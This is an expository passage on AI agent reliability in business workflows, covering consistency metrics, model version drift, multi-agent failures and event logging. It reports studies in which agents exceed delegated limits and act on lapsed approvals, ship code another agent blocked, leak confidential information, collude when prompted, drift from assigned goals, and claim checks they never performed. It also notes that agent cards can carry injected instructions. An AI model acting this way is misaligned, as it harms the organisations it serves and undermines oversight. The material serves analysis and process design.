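In the τ-bench benchmark, an agent handles customer-service tasks such as returning or exchanging an order, while another model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. Some of that inconsistency comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes from run to run.

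If each task had the same 61% chance of success and the runs were independent, pass^8 would be about 2%. The much higher figure means that the agent handles some tasks correctly nearly every time and others rarely.

The right remedy depends on whether an agent's failures are scattered across cases or concentrated in certain ones. Suppose two invoice-matching agents are each right 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of being right on any invoice. The second is always right on nine invoices in ten and always wrong on the tenth, perhaps because it cannot read a certain layout. Their pass^8 scores, the share of invoices handled correctly in all eight runs, are 43% and 90%. Running each invoice three times and taking the majority decision would raise the first agent's accuracy to about 97% but would not help the second, which needs a rule that sends the difficult layout to a person. Khatchadourian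 and Franco recommend taking a consensus of several runs for high-stakes decisions, which makes sense only after someone has checked that the failures are scattered.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are far more accurate but have improved less in consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that remained after a check for errors in the answer key, and ran each task five times.

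Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds on four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Scores remained low for all the models. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

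Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. A check that requires steps in one fixed order would therefore often flag harmless deviations. Many models were sensitive to rewording of their instructions, though they coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Someone who tidies up the wording of a prompt may unintentionally change the agent's decisions.

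The study used two benchmarks and one agent design for each, so its scores are weak evidence about a particular company's process. The tasks in τ-bench are also short, so *Beyond pass@1* (2026) extends pass^k to tasks of different lengths.

### When the model changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step.

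Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the paper, argued that they had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. The maths test in that version used only prime numbers. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite", and that neither did the divisions. In the coding test, the June model lost marks for adding explanatory text around its code, even when the code was correct.

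Chen and colleagues' scores of 84% in March and 51% in June come from a revised test in which half the numbers are composite, so always answering "prime" cannot explain the March score. But the reply left out composites with a factor below 30, and nearly all composites in the range have one. The March model could have done well on the revised test by spotting easy factors and guessing "prime" otherwise. Without being told to reason in steps, the March and June versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%. Most of the fall therefore came because the June model no longer wrote out its working, which fits the view that its behaviour had changed.

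For a business, the distinction between a changed behaviour and a lost ability matters mainly for fixing the problem, since a new prompt may restore a behaviour but not an ability. The damage can be the same in both cases. AI as Normal Technology points out that software built on a model can break when the model's behaviour changes. A company that relied on reading GPT-4's stated reasoning would have lost almost all of that reasoning between March and June.

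Recent studies measure changes in individual cases as well as averages. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, a task similar to judging whether a receipt belongs to an order. It counts a regression when a newer version gets a case wrong that the older one got right. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to 3.0 produced a regression rate of 22.6%, while moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced 2.3% with one of the prompts. Another prompt gave much higher rates for nearly all model families, so a company can't rely on the figure from someone else's test.

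Reverting to an older model can also make results worse. The upgrade from Llama 3 to 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, but returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements.

An improved average can hide new errors. If a new model version corrects 40 invoices in 1,000 but mishandles 20 that the old version processed correctly, accuracy still rises by two percentage points. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that predict which cases will get worse, across six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions' probabilities worked best on harder mathematics and code. No single signal worked throughout, so testing only the cases on which the new model is unsure would miss some of the new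 errors.

Providers can also change a service without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests) hourly for more than four months. Their test sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens with earlier readings. It found 36 likely changes at six of the providers, or between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year. The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory trials it could detect a single step of additional training.

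Because the method is so sensitive, an alarm could be caused by a different model, a hidden instruction or new hardware, and the change might have no effect on invoices. The method also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, so that a small change in the model shows up in the text itself. The paper reports a trial of this approach on 131 endpoints.

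### Long tasks and accumulated memory

An agent's behaviour can also shift within one task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They had models manage a simulated share portfolio with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal but did not order them to switch. The drift score is the drop in the proportion of the budget spent on suitable investments, compared with a run without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

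Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given the emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters. They then let an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drift for 30 quarters before a newer one took over. Several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble acting on it, so they could have passed a check of their reasoning but failed a check of their trades.

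These results come from simulations with ten runs per setting, and an inherited history had a different effect when Menon and colleagues tested it in a simulated emergency room. The findings are still relevant to ordinary upgrades. If a company changes models halfway through a long supplier dispute, the new model receives the old one's messages as part of the case and can pick up errors from them, as one agent can from another. Restarting from the invoice, the order and the emails would be safer than continuing the old conversation.

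Memory that an agent keeps between cases carries a similar risk. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating a model upgrade as a memory migration too. The team should test the new model with the existing memory, rebuild the indexes used to search it, and keep the source records where policy allows.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the matching agent decides 98% of invoices correctly, and the company wants to know if a new version has dropped to 95%. That fall would more than double the errors, from 20 to 50 per 1,000 invoices. The usual approximation for the number of cases per version is

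n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Detecting the fall from 98% to 95% takes about 460 cases per version. A fall from 98% to 97% takes about 3,000, and one from 98% to 90% takes just over 100. With 50 cases per version, the company would notice the fall to 95% at best about one time in five.

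Running 46 invoices ten times each provides less information than running 460 different invoices once. Failures cluster on particular invoices, so the repeat runs mostly produce the same information.

Testing both versions on the same invoices is more efficient, and the tester then looks only at those on which they disagree. If, out of 1,000 invoices, the new version gets 40 wrong that the old version got right and corrects ten of the old version's errors, chance alone would be unlikely to produce that imbalance. When the versions disagree on 5% of invoices, as here, about 340 shared invoices would be enough to detect the three-point fall. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies paired tests to repeated runs to find individual tasks on which an agent has become less consistent.

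Some disagreements between the old and new versions are run-to-run variation, so the tester should also compare repeated runs of the old version. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) applies this logic by measuring how far scores move both when nothing has changed and after matched changes to the prompt.

Testing for rare but serious errors takes far more cases. To be 95% confident that an agent sends money to the wrong account less than once in 1,000 payments, a company would need about 3,000 test payments with no such errors. A rule in the payment system is likely to be a cheaper way to guard against such errors than testing.

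### Controlling versions and changes

Version pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of whichever one is current. Chen and colleagues compared two such versions, so a customer who had pinned the March version would not have seen the June behaviour straight away. Pinning stops working when the provider retires the version. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but sometimes only two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4, o1 and several other models for 23 October 2026.

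Kim searched the code-hosting site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Not all of the late projects had broken. Coders classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to live software that had failed, and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Open-source projects may also be less well maintained than a company's payment software. Silent failures are more worrying than visible ones. The software had hidden the error in 8% of genuine migrations, including one dog-breed identifier that returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

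Pinning a version also does not stop the provider from changing the hardware and serving software, or help the model handle new kinds of invoice. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider can force it to retire the model, but the company has to maintain the model itself.

A fixed test set is a collection of past cases with known correct results, which the company reruns after every change. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio uses one. The team runs the tests on a new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until all the tests pass. It then runs separate regression tests on its current workload. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, about as long as Anthropic's minimum notice, and the procedure later cut this to a couple of weeks.

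Repeatedly rewriting prompts until they pass a test can overfit them to the test cases, so the final check needs invoices that nobody used for the rewriting. The test set also goes out of date. If it contains no quarterly bills, testing won't show that the agent mishandles them. A process with several model calls needs tests for each call. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises treating a model migration as a full software release and revalidating every prompt.

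In a staged release, a company first runs the new version alongside the old one without letting it act, then gives it a small share of live cases, and expands that share if the results remain acceptable. This limits the damage from a bad version, but it can be slow. A company with 1,000 invoices a week that gives the new version 5% of them needs more than nine weeks to reach 460 cases, which is longer than a 60-day notice period. Errors may also not surface until a supplier complains or the accounts close at month-end. The first stage can use every invoice, but it can't show how suppliers or other agents respond to the new version's decisions.

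A revalidation trigger is an event that makes an existing approval lapse. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, discarding the old behavioural baseline, and reinstating the agent only after it passes validation again. The reasoning is that ordinary change control would miss a provider's release because the company didn't make the change.

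The proposal compares agents' chains of thought with the baseline, which is hard for hosted models that return only summaries of their reasoning. Suspension also requires staff or older software that can take over the work. A trigger tied to announcements does not fire when a provider makes an unannounced change or when suppliers alter their invoices. A company therefore also needs periodic tests and a limit on how far live results may move before someone investigates.

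### Approving a system once

Relying on a one-time approval is risky because the approval rests on tests of a particular model, prompt, set of tools and mix of cases. Some of these change without the company's consent, and sometimes without its knowledge. The test results then no longer describe the system in use. Chauvin and colleagues make this point about regulators, whose initial assessments assume that a provider will keep serving the same model.

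The argument applies to some parts of a process more than others. For example, ordinary code enforces the $1,000 approval limit, so a new model does not require revalidating it. Run-to-run variation alone does not justify repeated approval either, because a large enough initial test can measure it.

The argument also does not establish how often to retest. A company that tests weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. If it uses only 50 invoices per test, it will also miss most moderate declines. In benchmarks, the measured effect of version changes ranges from about 2% to more than 20% of judgements, but these figures do not measure how often a model update has caused a company to pay the wrong amount.

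A more workable approval would have an expiry date and list the model version, prompts, tools and kinds of invoice that the tests covered. A change to any listed item would require new tests, in proportion to what could go wrong. A reworded email to suppliers might need a few dozen test cases, while a new model that decides which invoices to pay might need several hundred.

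## Interactions between agents

Approval of every model, prompt and tool in a process can still miss faults that arise only when agents work together. Suppose the company in the invoice example tests its reading, matching and payment agents separately, and all three pass. The matching agent received correct invoice data in those tests, but in live use it receives whatever the reading agent sends, and other agents may change the records it consults.

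### Three kinds of contact

A company controls both agents in an internal handoff, such as when the reading agent passes extracted fields to the matching agent. It can log what one agent sent and what the other received, and change either agent if something goes missing.

Agents can also affect each other through shared data or a shared customer without exchanging any messages. For example, a customer complains about a damaged order and a support agent grants a refund. Meanwhile, a delivery agent reads the courier's damage report and ships a replacement. Each agent follows its instructions, but the customer gets both. Neither agent's trace includes the other's actions, so the company will find the duplicate compensation only if it compares the traces by order number.

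Agents of different organisations may negotiate or trade with each other. If the packaging supplier has an agent that answers billing queries, that agent works for the supplier, which would rather be paid for 240 cartons than for 200. Each company can see only its own records and its own agent's instructions.

De Giacomo and colleagues analyse how much a process designer can settle in advance. A designer with central control can dictate every agent's strategy. If the agents choose their own strategies, the designer must either state what each may assume about the others or rely on all of them to pursue their own goals rationally. The mathematics assumes that every agent sees the full history of the case, which is plausible inside one company but not between a company and its supplier.

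### What the Agent2Agent protocol leaves out

Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 as a common way for agents from different vendors to delegate work to one another. The developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the first stable version to March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organisations and production use in several industries. However, the foundation was promoting its own project, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much.

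Suppose the warehouse received only 200 of the 240 cartons, and the company's matching agent needs proof of delivery from the supplier's agent. The matching agent first fetches the other agent's card, a file that gives that agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. It then sends its request as a message. The supplier's agent opens a task with an identifier and reports the task's state, such as working, waiting for authorisation, completed or failed. Finally, it returns the result, in this case a delivery note.

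The supplier's agent does not have to reveal how it got the note. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. Ghumare explains that the requesting side does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

An auditor at the company would therefore find the request, the task's identifier and states, and the delivery note. These records do not show whether the supplier's agent retrieved the note from the carrier or generated it from the purchase order. They also do not show which model the agent used or whether a person reviewed the answer. In the early specification, even the message history is an optional part of the task record.

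This design lets a supplier keep its agent's instructions private, which matters because they might include the lowest price it will accept. A customer that needs more evidence has to get it another way, such as through a contract that lets it inspect the supplier's logs in a dispute.

Version 1.0 supports signed cards. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since its owner signed it, but Ghumare points out that the company must decide separately whether to trust that owner. The card's text also enters the requesting model's input, so a malicious card can contain instructions aimed at that model. Because each layer of software keeps separate records, Ghumare advises developers to label their logs with the task's identifier. If both companies do this, they can match their records when they later investigate a case.

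### How faults pass from agent to agent

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Salesforce, covers more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The 488 scenarios included legal work, customer records and contract negotiation, and the models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own documents and credentials and could reach the others only through messages. The researchers compared what agents claimed with logs of what they had done, and sorted the failures into 20 types. Much of the sorting was automatic, and people checked the important cases. The study is evidence of which failures occur, but not of how often they occur in business.

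Information can be lost in a handoff when the sending agent passes on only part of the information it has. For example, the reading agent may extract the quantity, price and total from an invoice but drop the supplier's note "40 cartons to follow next week". The matching agent then finds 240 cartons billed and 200 received, with no explanation for the difference.

In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, information often failed to move because no agent asked for it. Lead agents could consult a directory of the other agents, but whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether their task named the documents the others held. In an antitrust case, the final deliverable listed an expert's report as "not provided" even though another agent had it. The lead had never contacted that agent. Lead agents also often filed their work before the agents they had asked could reply, particularly in larger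 teams.

Once a false statement enters a message, the next agent tends to accept it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no trace in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some agents redid calculations. One lead agent accepted website text quoted by another agent and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. Agents also did not always act on the contradictions they noticed. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait conflicted with a warehouse list of available units, but still abandoned the purchase.

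*From Spark to Fire* (2026) traced this spread by planting an error in the first agent's instructions and measuring the share of agents that adopted it. When agents acted one after another, the share rose in steps as the error moved down the chain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar chain that produced a confident probability because the later stages had not checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Doubt can also be lost between agents. If the reading agent was unsure of a blurred figure, the payment agent can't tell that from the message "Matched, $1,200".

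An agent's authority can also widen when limits are lost in delegation. Suppose the accounts manager allows a coordinating agent to settle disputes with the packaging supplier for up to $200 until the end of the month. The agent delegates the job with the message "Settle the dispute with the packaging supplier." The second agent could agree to $400 the following month without breaking any instruction it received. Shekkizhar and colleagues found cases where price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements were lost or altered in delegation, and where agents acted on lapsed approvals. In software-release tasks, one agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the agent with the power to release the code shipped it anyway.

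Under A2A, an agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause its task and send the request back up the chain. According to Ghumare, the pause authorises nothing, and agents must not assume that a credential obtained for one interruption covers later messages. Credentials should also travel through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. These rules would not restore a $200 limit that an agent left out of its message, but the payment system could enforce the limit if it stored the manager's authorisation and checked every settlement against it.

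### Permitted acts that break a rule together

In collective rule-breaking, each agent follows its own rules, but the agents' acts together break a rule for the process as a whole. Suppose the reading agent treats invoice 7731 as two deliveries of 120 cartons, and the payment agent proposes two payments of $600. Neither payment exceeds $1,000, so the payment system releases $1,200 without the approval that the company requires for such a purchase. This can happen without any agent intending to avoid the limit.

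Cognizant's *How to Govern Agentic Systems in Real Time* (2026) gives a banking example in which the transfers in a session are individually acceptable but together cross a risk threshold. Cognizant sells software that monitors agents, and the example illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

A permitted choice can also let an agent avoid a control. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a travel-expense process in which internal expenses need a manager's approval, while customer-facing ones need only a document check. The traveller chooses the label, and the process cannot verify it. A traveller with good documents therefore has an incentive to choose "customer-facing" whatever the purpose of the trip. The expense handler then correctly approves the well-documented claim, and the manager never sees it. An agent that files claims for hundreds of employees could discover this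 and label every claim "customer-facing".

To catch collective rule-breaking, a company needs a rule about the total and a way to decide which acts belong together. Adding up payments by invoice number would catch the split invoice, but it would miss a single purchase that the supplier bills on two invoices. Adding them up by supplier and week would catch both, but it would also send two unrelated $600 orders for approval. If the acts are spread across two companies, each may lack the records needed to add them up.

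### Conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together, as when one agent refunds a customer and another sends a replacement. Conflict arises when agents' goals clash. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between two suppliers' agents that keep their prices high.

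Agents can serve their own side badly in a conflict even when the outcome looks fine. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a vendor's agent and a client's agent negotiated compensation for a breach of a service contract. Both filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the breach. In other scenarios, buyers' agents routinely revealed their private spending policies to sellers. If the matching agent told the supplier's agent that payments under $1,000 need no approval, the supplier could divide its invoices into smaller amounts to avoid approval.

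Negotiating agents also missed better deals. Of 175 valid agreements in the contract scenarios, 73 left unclaimed gains that the two sides could have shared. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which favours the fastest seller over the best one.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that whether buyer models colluded depended on the model and the prompt. When the prompt encouraged collusion, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. Without that encouragement, none colluded. This is mildly reassuring, but a company cannot see what instructions its suppliers' agents have received.

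The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can access another organisation's systems without permission, but those agents were in a test environment, not a business process.

### Twenty steps at 98% each

Suppose a process has 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a case succeeds only if every step does. If failures are independent, only about 67% of cases succeed (0.98²⁰), even though each step seems reliable on its own. For 95% of cases to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

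In practice, failures are rarely independent. A blurred scan can cause errors in the agent that first reads it and in every later agent that uses it, and agents built on the same model may misunderstand the same phrase. If the average success rate per step stays at 98%, this correlation raises the chance that a whole case succeeds, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases.

For example, suppose 90% of invoices are easy, with a 99.5% success rate at each step, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 84.5%. The average is still 98%. About 90% of the easy invoices and 3% of the hard ones get through all 20 steps, which makes 82% overall. If all the failures fell on the same 2% of invoices, the figure would reach 98%. It could drop below 67% only if invoices that failed at one step tended to be less likely to fail at others. In the extreme case, where no invoice fails at more than one step,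 it would be 60%.

An error that causes further errors does not lower the 67% figure, because the case had already failed, but it does affect how a company should measure each step. If the matching agent's 98% comes from live cases, some of its failures began with the reading agent, and multiplying the two agents' rates counts those failures twice. The calculation also assumes that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. The 67% is therefore a reason to measure how many whole cases succeed, but it is a poor substitute for that measurement.

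### What the failure studies measured

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines traces from existing systems. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it identifies 14 types of failure, and its dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the same classification to its own agents, lists types such as ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification and stopping too early.

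*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives shares for the three main groups of failures, apparently from an earlier edition with just over 200 traces. Problems in how people had specified the system accounted for 41.8%, misalignment between agents for 36.9%, and inadequate checking of the work for 21.3%. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not be enough, because an organisation of capable members can still fail if its structure is flawed. The lapses that Shekkizhar and colleagues found in 2026 models are consistent with this.

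These percentages describe how failures divide into types, not how often a process fails. Studies that analyse only runs that ended incorrectly, such as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), also cannot show how often the same lapses occur in runs that end well.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, compared single agents with teams. The researchers tested five arrangements with up to nine models on six benchmarks. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 260 configurations used the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

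| Arrangement | How the agents worked together | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent did everything | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents worked alone; software joined their results | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debated with one another | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator divided and checked the work | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
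| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The factors in the last column estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one, which would be impossible here because the single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of actual task failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the averages in the table imply about 1.2 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other teams. After the researchers controlled for the other measures, error amplification had no significant overall effect on performance. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless quotes the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem about failure probabilities. The theorem assumes independent errors and implies that a team of n agents fails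 at most n times as often as one.

The average effect of using a team of agents instead of one was close to zero (−0.3%), but it varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On Workbench, a benchmark of common business activities, the effects ranged from −11% to +6%.

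In the study, adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. A matching agent that is right 98% of the time is well above that threshold. The study held the total computing budget fixed, so each member of a team had less room to reason than an agent working alone. The result is therefore evidence against splitting up a job that one agent already does well, but weaker evidence against keeping that agent's budget intact and adding a separate reviewer. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each of their results has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way.

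### When a second agent helps

Checking reduced some errors in Kim and colleagues' experiments. In teams where a coordinator or other agents reviewed the work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% on the financial tasks, whose numerical answers are easier to check. Factual errors rose by 4.6% among independent agents. A coordinator also helped agents retain necessary context, which they omitted in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. In hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents, coordination failed in 12.4% of cases. Fewer factual errors did not mean more completed tasks on average, as the success rates in the table show.

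A reviewing agent catches fewer errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose the matching agent mishandles 20 invoices in 1,000. A second agent that catches 90% of such errors would leave two bad invoices. If the second agent uses the same model and reads the same faulty data, it might miss half of the 20 errors, leaving ten. A reviewer that wrongly stops 1% of the correct invoices would also send about ten good ones to a person.

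Adding agents does not necessarily lead to more checking. Across 180 negotiation runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that teams of four agents scored lower than teams of two. Agents checked one another's work only when the procedure forced them to, such as when software compared two results and rejected a mismatch. Some rules made it unnecessary to detect deception. For example, a sealed-bid auction that always awarded the item to the highest authorised bid worked even when some bidders were deceptive.

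For the invoice process, this favours using ordinary code to compare the billed quantity with the warehouse's own record. A second agent is more useful for judgements, such as whether "heavy-duty cartons" and "double-wall cartons" are the same product. It should read the purchase order and the supplier's email itself rather than rely on the matching agent's message.

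## Recording and checking intermediate steps

Whether a person, a second agent or ordinary code checks how a process handled an invoice, the check depends on what the process recorded. Agent software usually records a lot, but mostly to help programmers find bugs. Process mining, a family of methods for reconstructing how a process actually runs, needs the same information in a stricter form called an event log.

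### From raw records to an event log

Each row of an event log describes one event and must include a case identifier, an activity name and a time. For agents, a company can add the agent's name, the arguments the agent passed to a tool (such as an order number) and the cost of the model call.

Suppose the matching agent's raw log contains a query to a table called "goods_receipts" with the value 5512. Someone has to decide that such queries count as the activity "fetch goods receipt" and write code that links order 5512 to its invoice. Part of the event log for invoice 7731 might then look like this.

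| Case | Activity | Time | Agent | Tool arguments | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 | Read invoice | 09:00:05 | Reading agent | None | $0.004 |
| 7731 | Fetch purchase order | 09:00:11 | Matching agent | Order 5512 | $0.002 |
| 7731 | Fetch goods receipt | 09:00:13 | Matching agent | Order 5512 | $0.002 |
| 7731 | Hand over as matched | 09:00:18 | Matching agent | $1,200 | $0.003 |
| 7731 | Propose payment | 09:00:22 | Payment agent | $1,200, account on file | $0.002 |

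Activity names have to repeat across cases, because software cannot count a step if every query has its own label. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu and colleagues point out that monitoring products such as LangSmith and Langfuse track agents' costs, delays and errors but lack standard activity names. Their format has six types of event: a user's prompt, the start and finish of an agent's work, a model call, a tool call, and a transfer to another agent. It follows XES, an established standard for event logs, so existing process-mining software can read it.

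The choice of case identifier affects what a check can find. Vu and colleagues treat a whole conversation as one case and assume that every message in it concerns the first request. That works for a customer ordering coffee, but a matching agent might work through ten invoices in one session. Using the invoice number as the identifier would separate them, but would hide the link between two invoices for the same order. Newer object-centric formats can link one event to an invoice, an order and a receipt, but according to Vu and colleagues, they need new or adapted process-mining algorithms.

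Their format also records each model call as a single event, whatever happens inside it, so the table above has no row for the comparison of billed and received quantities. The company could add one by giving the agent a comparison tool, written in ordinary code, that logs both quantities and the result.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for records of how software runs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardize the names of operations, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and of the details recorded with them. If two vendors' agents follow the conventions, a company can use the same code to turn both sets of records into an event log.

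| Requirement level | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, model provider |
| Required when available | Agent's name and version, conversation identifier, model requested |
| Recommended | Model that actually responded, numbers of tokens, temperature |
| Recorded only if someone opts in | Messages (including the arguments of tool calls), system instructions, tool definitions |

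OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also make the search text and the retrieved documents opt-in. With the default settings, a company might see that the matching agent searched the receipts database but not which receipt it got. The fields for agents include a conversation identifier but nothing like an invoice number, so the company has to add one itself. Recording both the model requested and the model that responded helps when investigating drift, since the two can differ.

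Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises having the agent making a handoff record it and the receiving agent record its own work under its own name. The handoff then appears in the log even if the receiving agent records nothing. An agent without a name shows up in Honeycomb's timeline as "Unknown".

The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release from that repository. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every OpenTelemetry release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. OpenTelemetry tells makers of recording software built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default. Two of a company's agents may therefore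 record the same fact under different names, and a check that looks for only one name will miss records that use the other.

### Discovery, conformance and variants

Process discovery builds a map of the process from the log, without a prior description of how it should run. In the simplest kind of map, a directly-follows graph, each arrow from one activity to another is labelled with the number of times the second immediately followed the first. Suppose the arrow from "fetch purchase order" to "hand over as matched" is labelled 50. The graph does not show whether, in each of those 50 cases, the agent skipped the goods receipt or fetched it before the purchase order.

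Variant analysis groups the cases that have the same sequence of activities and counts each group. It would separate the invoices without a receipt from those with an early receipt, but it does not show whether either group ran as it should. Conformance checking tests this by comparing recorded traces with a model or rule for how the process should run.

### One skipped step and one harmless change

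Suppose the company's model requires the five activities in the order logged for invoice 7731. On invoice 7732, the matching agent never fetches the goods receipt. On invoice 7733, it fetches the receipt before the purchase order, which does no harm.

A common way to score such traces is token replay. These tokens are markers that move through a diagram of the process and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models read. One token starts the case. Each activity consumes the token that the preceding activity produced, and produces one for the next. When an activity occurs without its token, the software supplies the missing one, counts it, and carries on. When the case ends, the software consumes the final token and counts any others that remain. The fitness of the trace is

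f = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

where m is the number of missing tokens, c the number consumed, r the number remaining and p the number produced. A trace that follows the model exactly scores 1.

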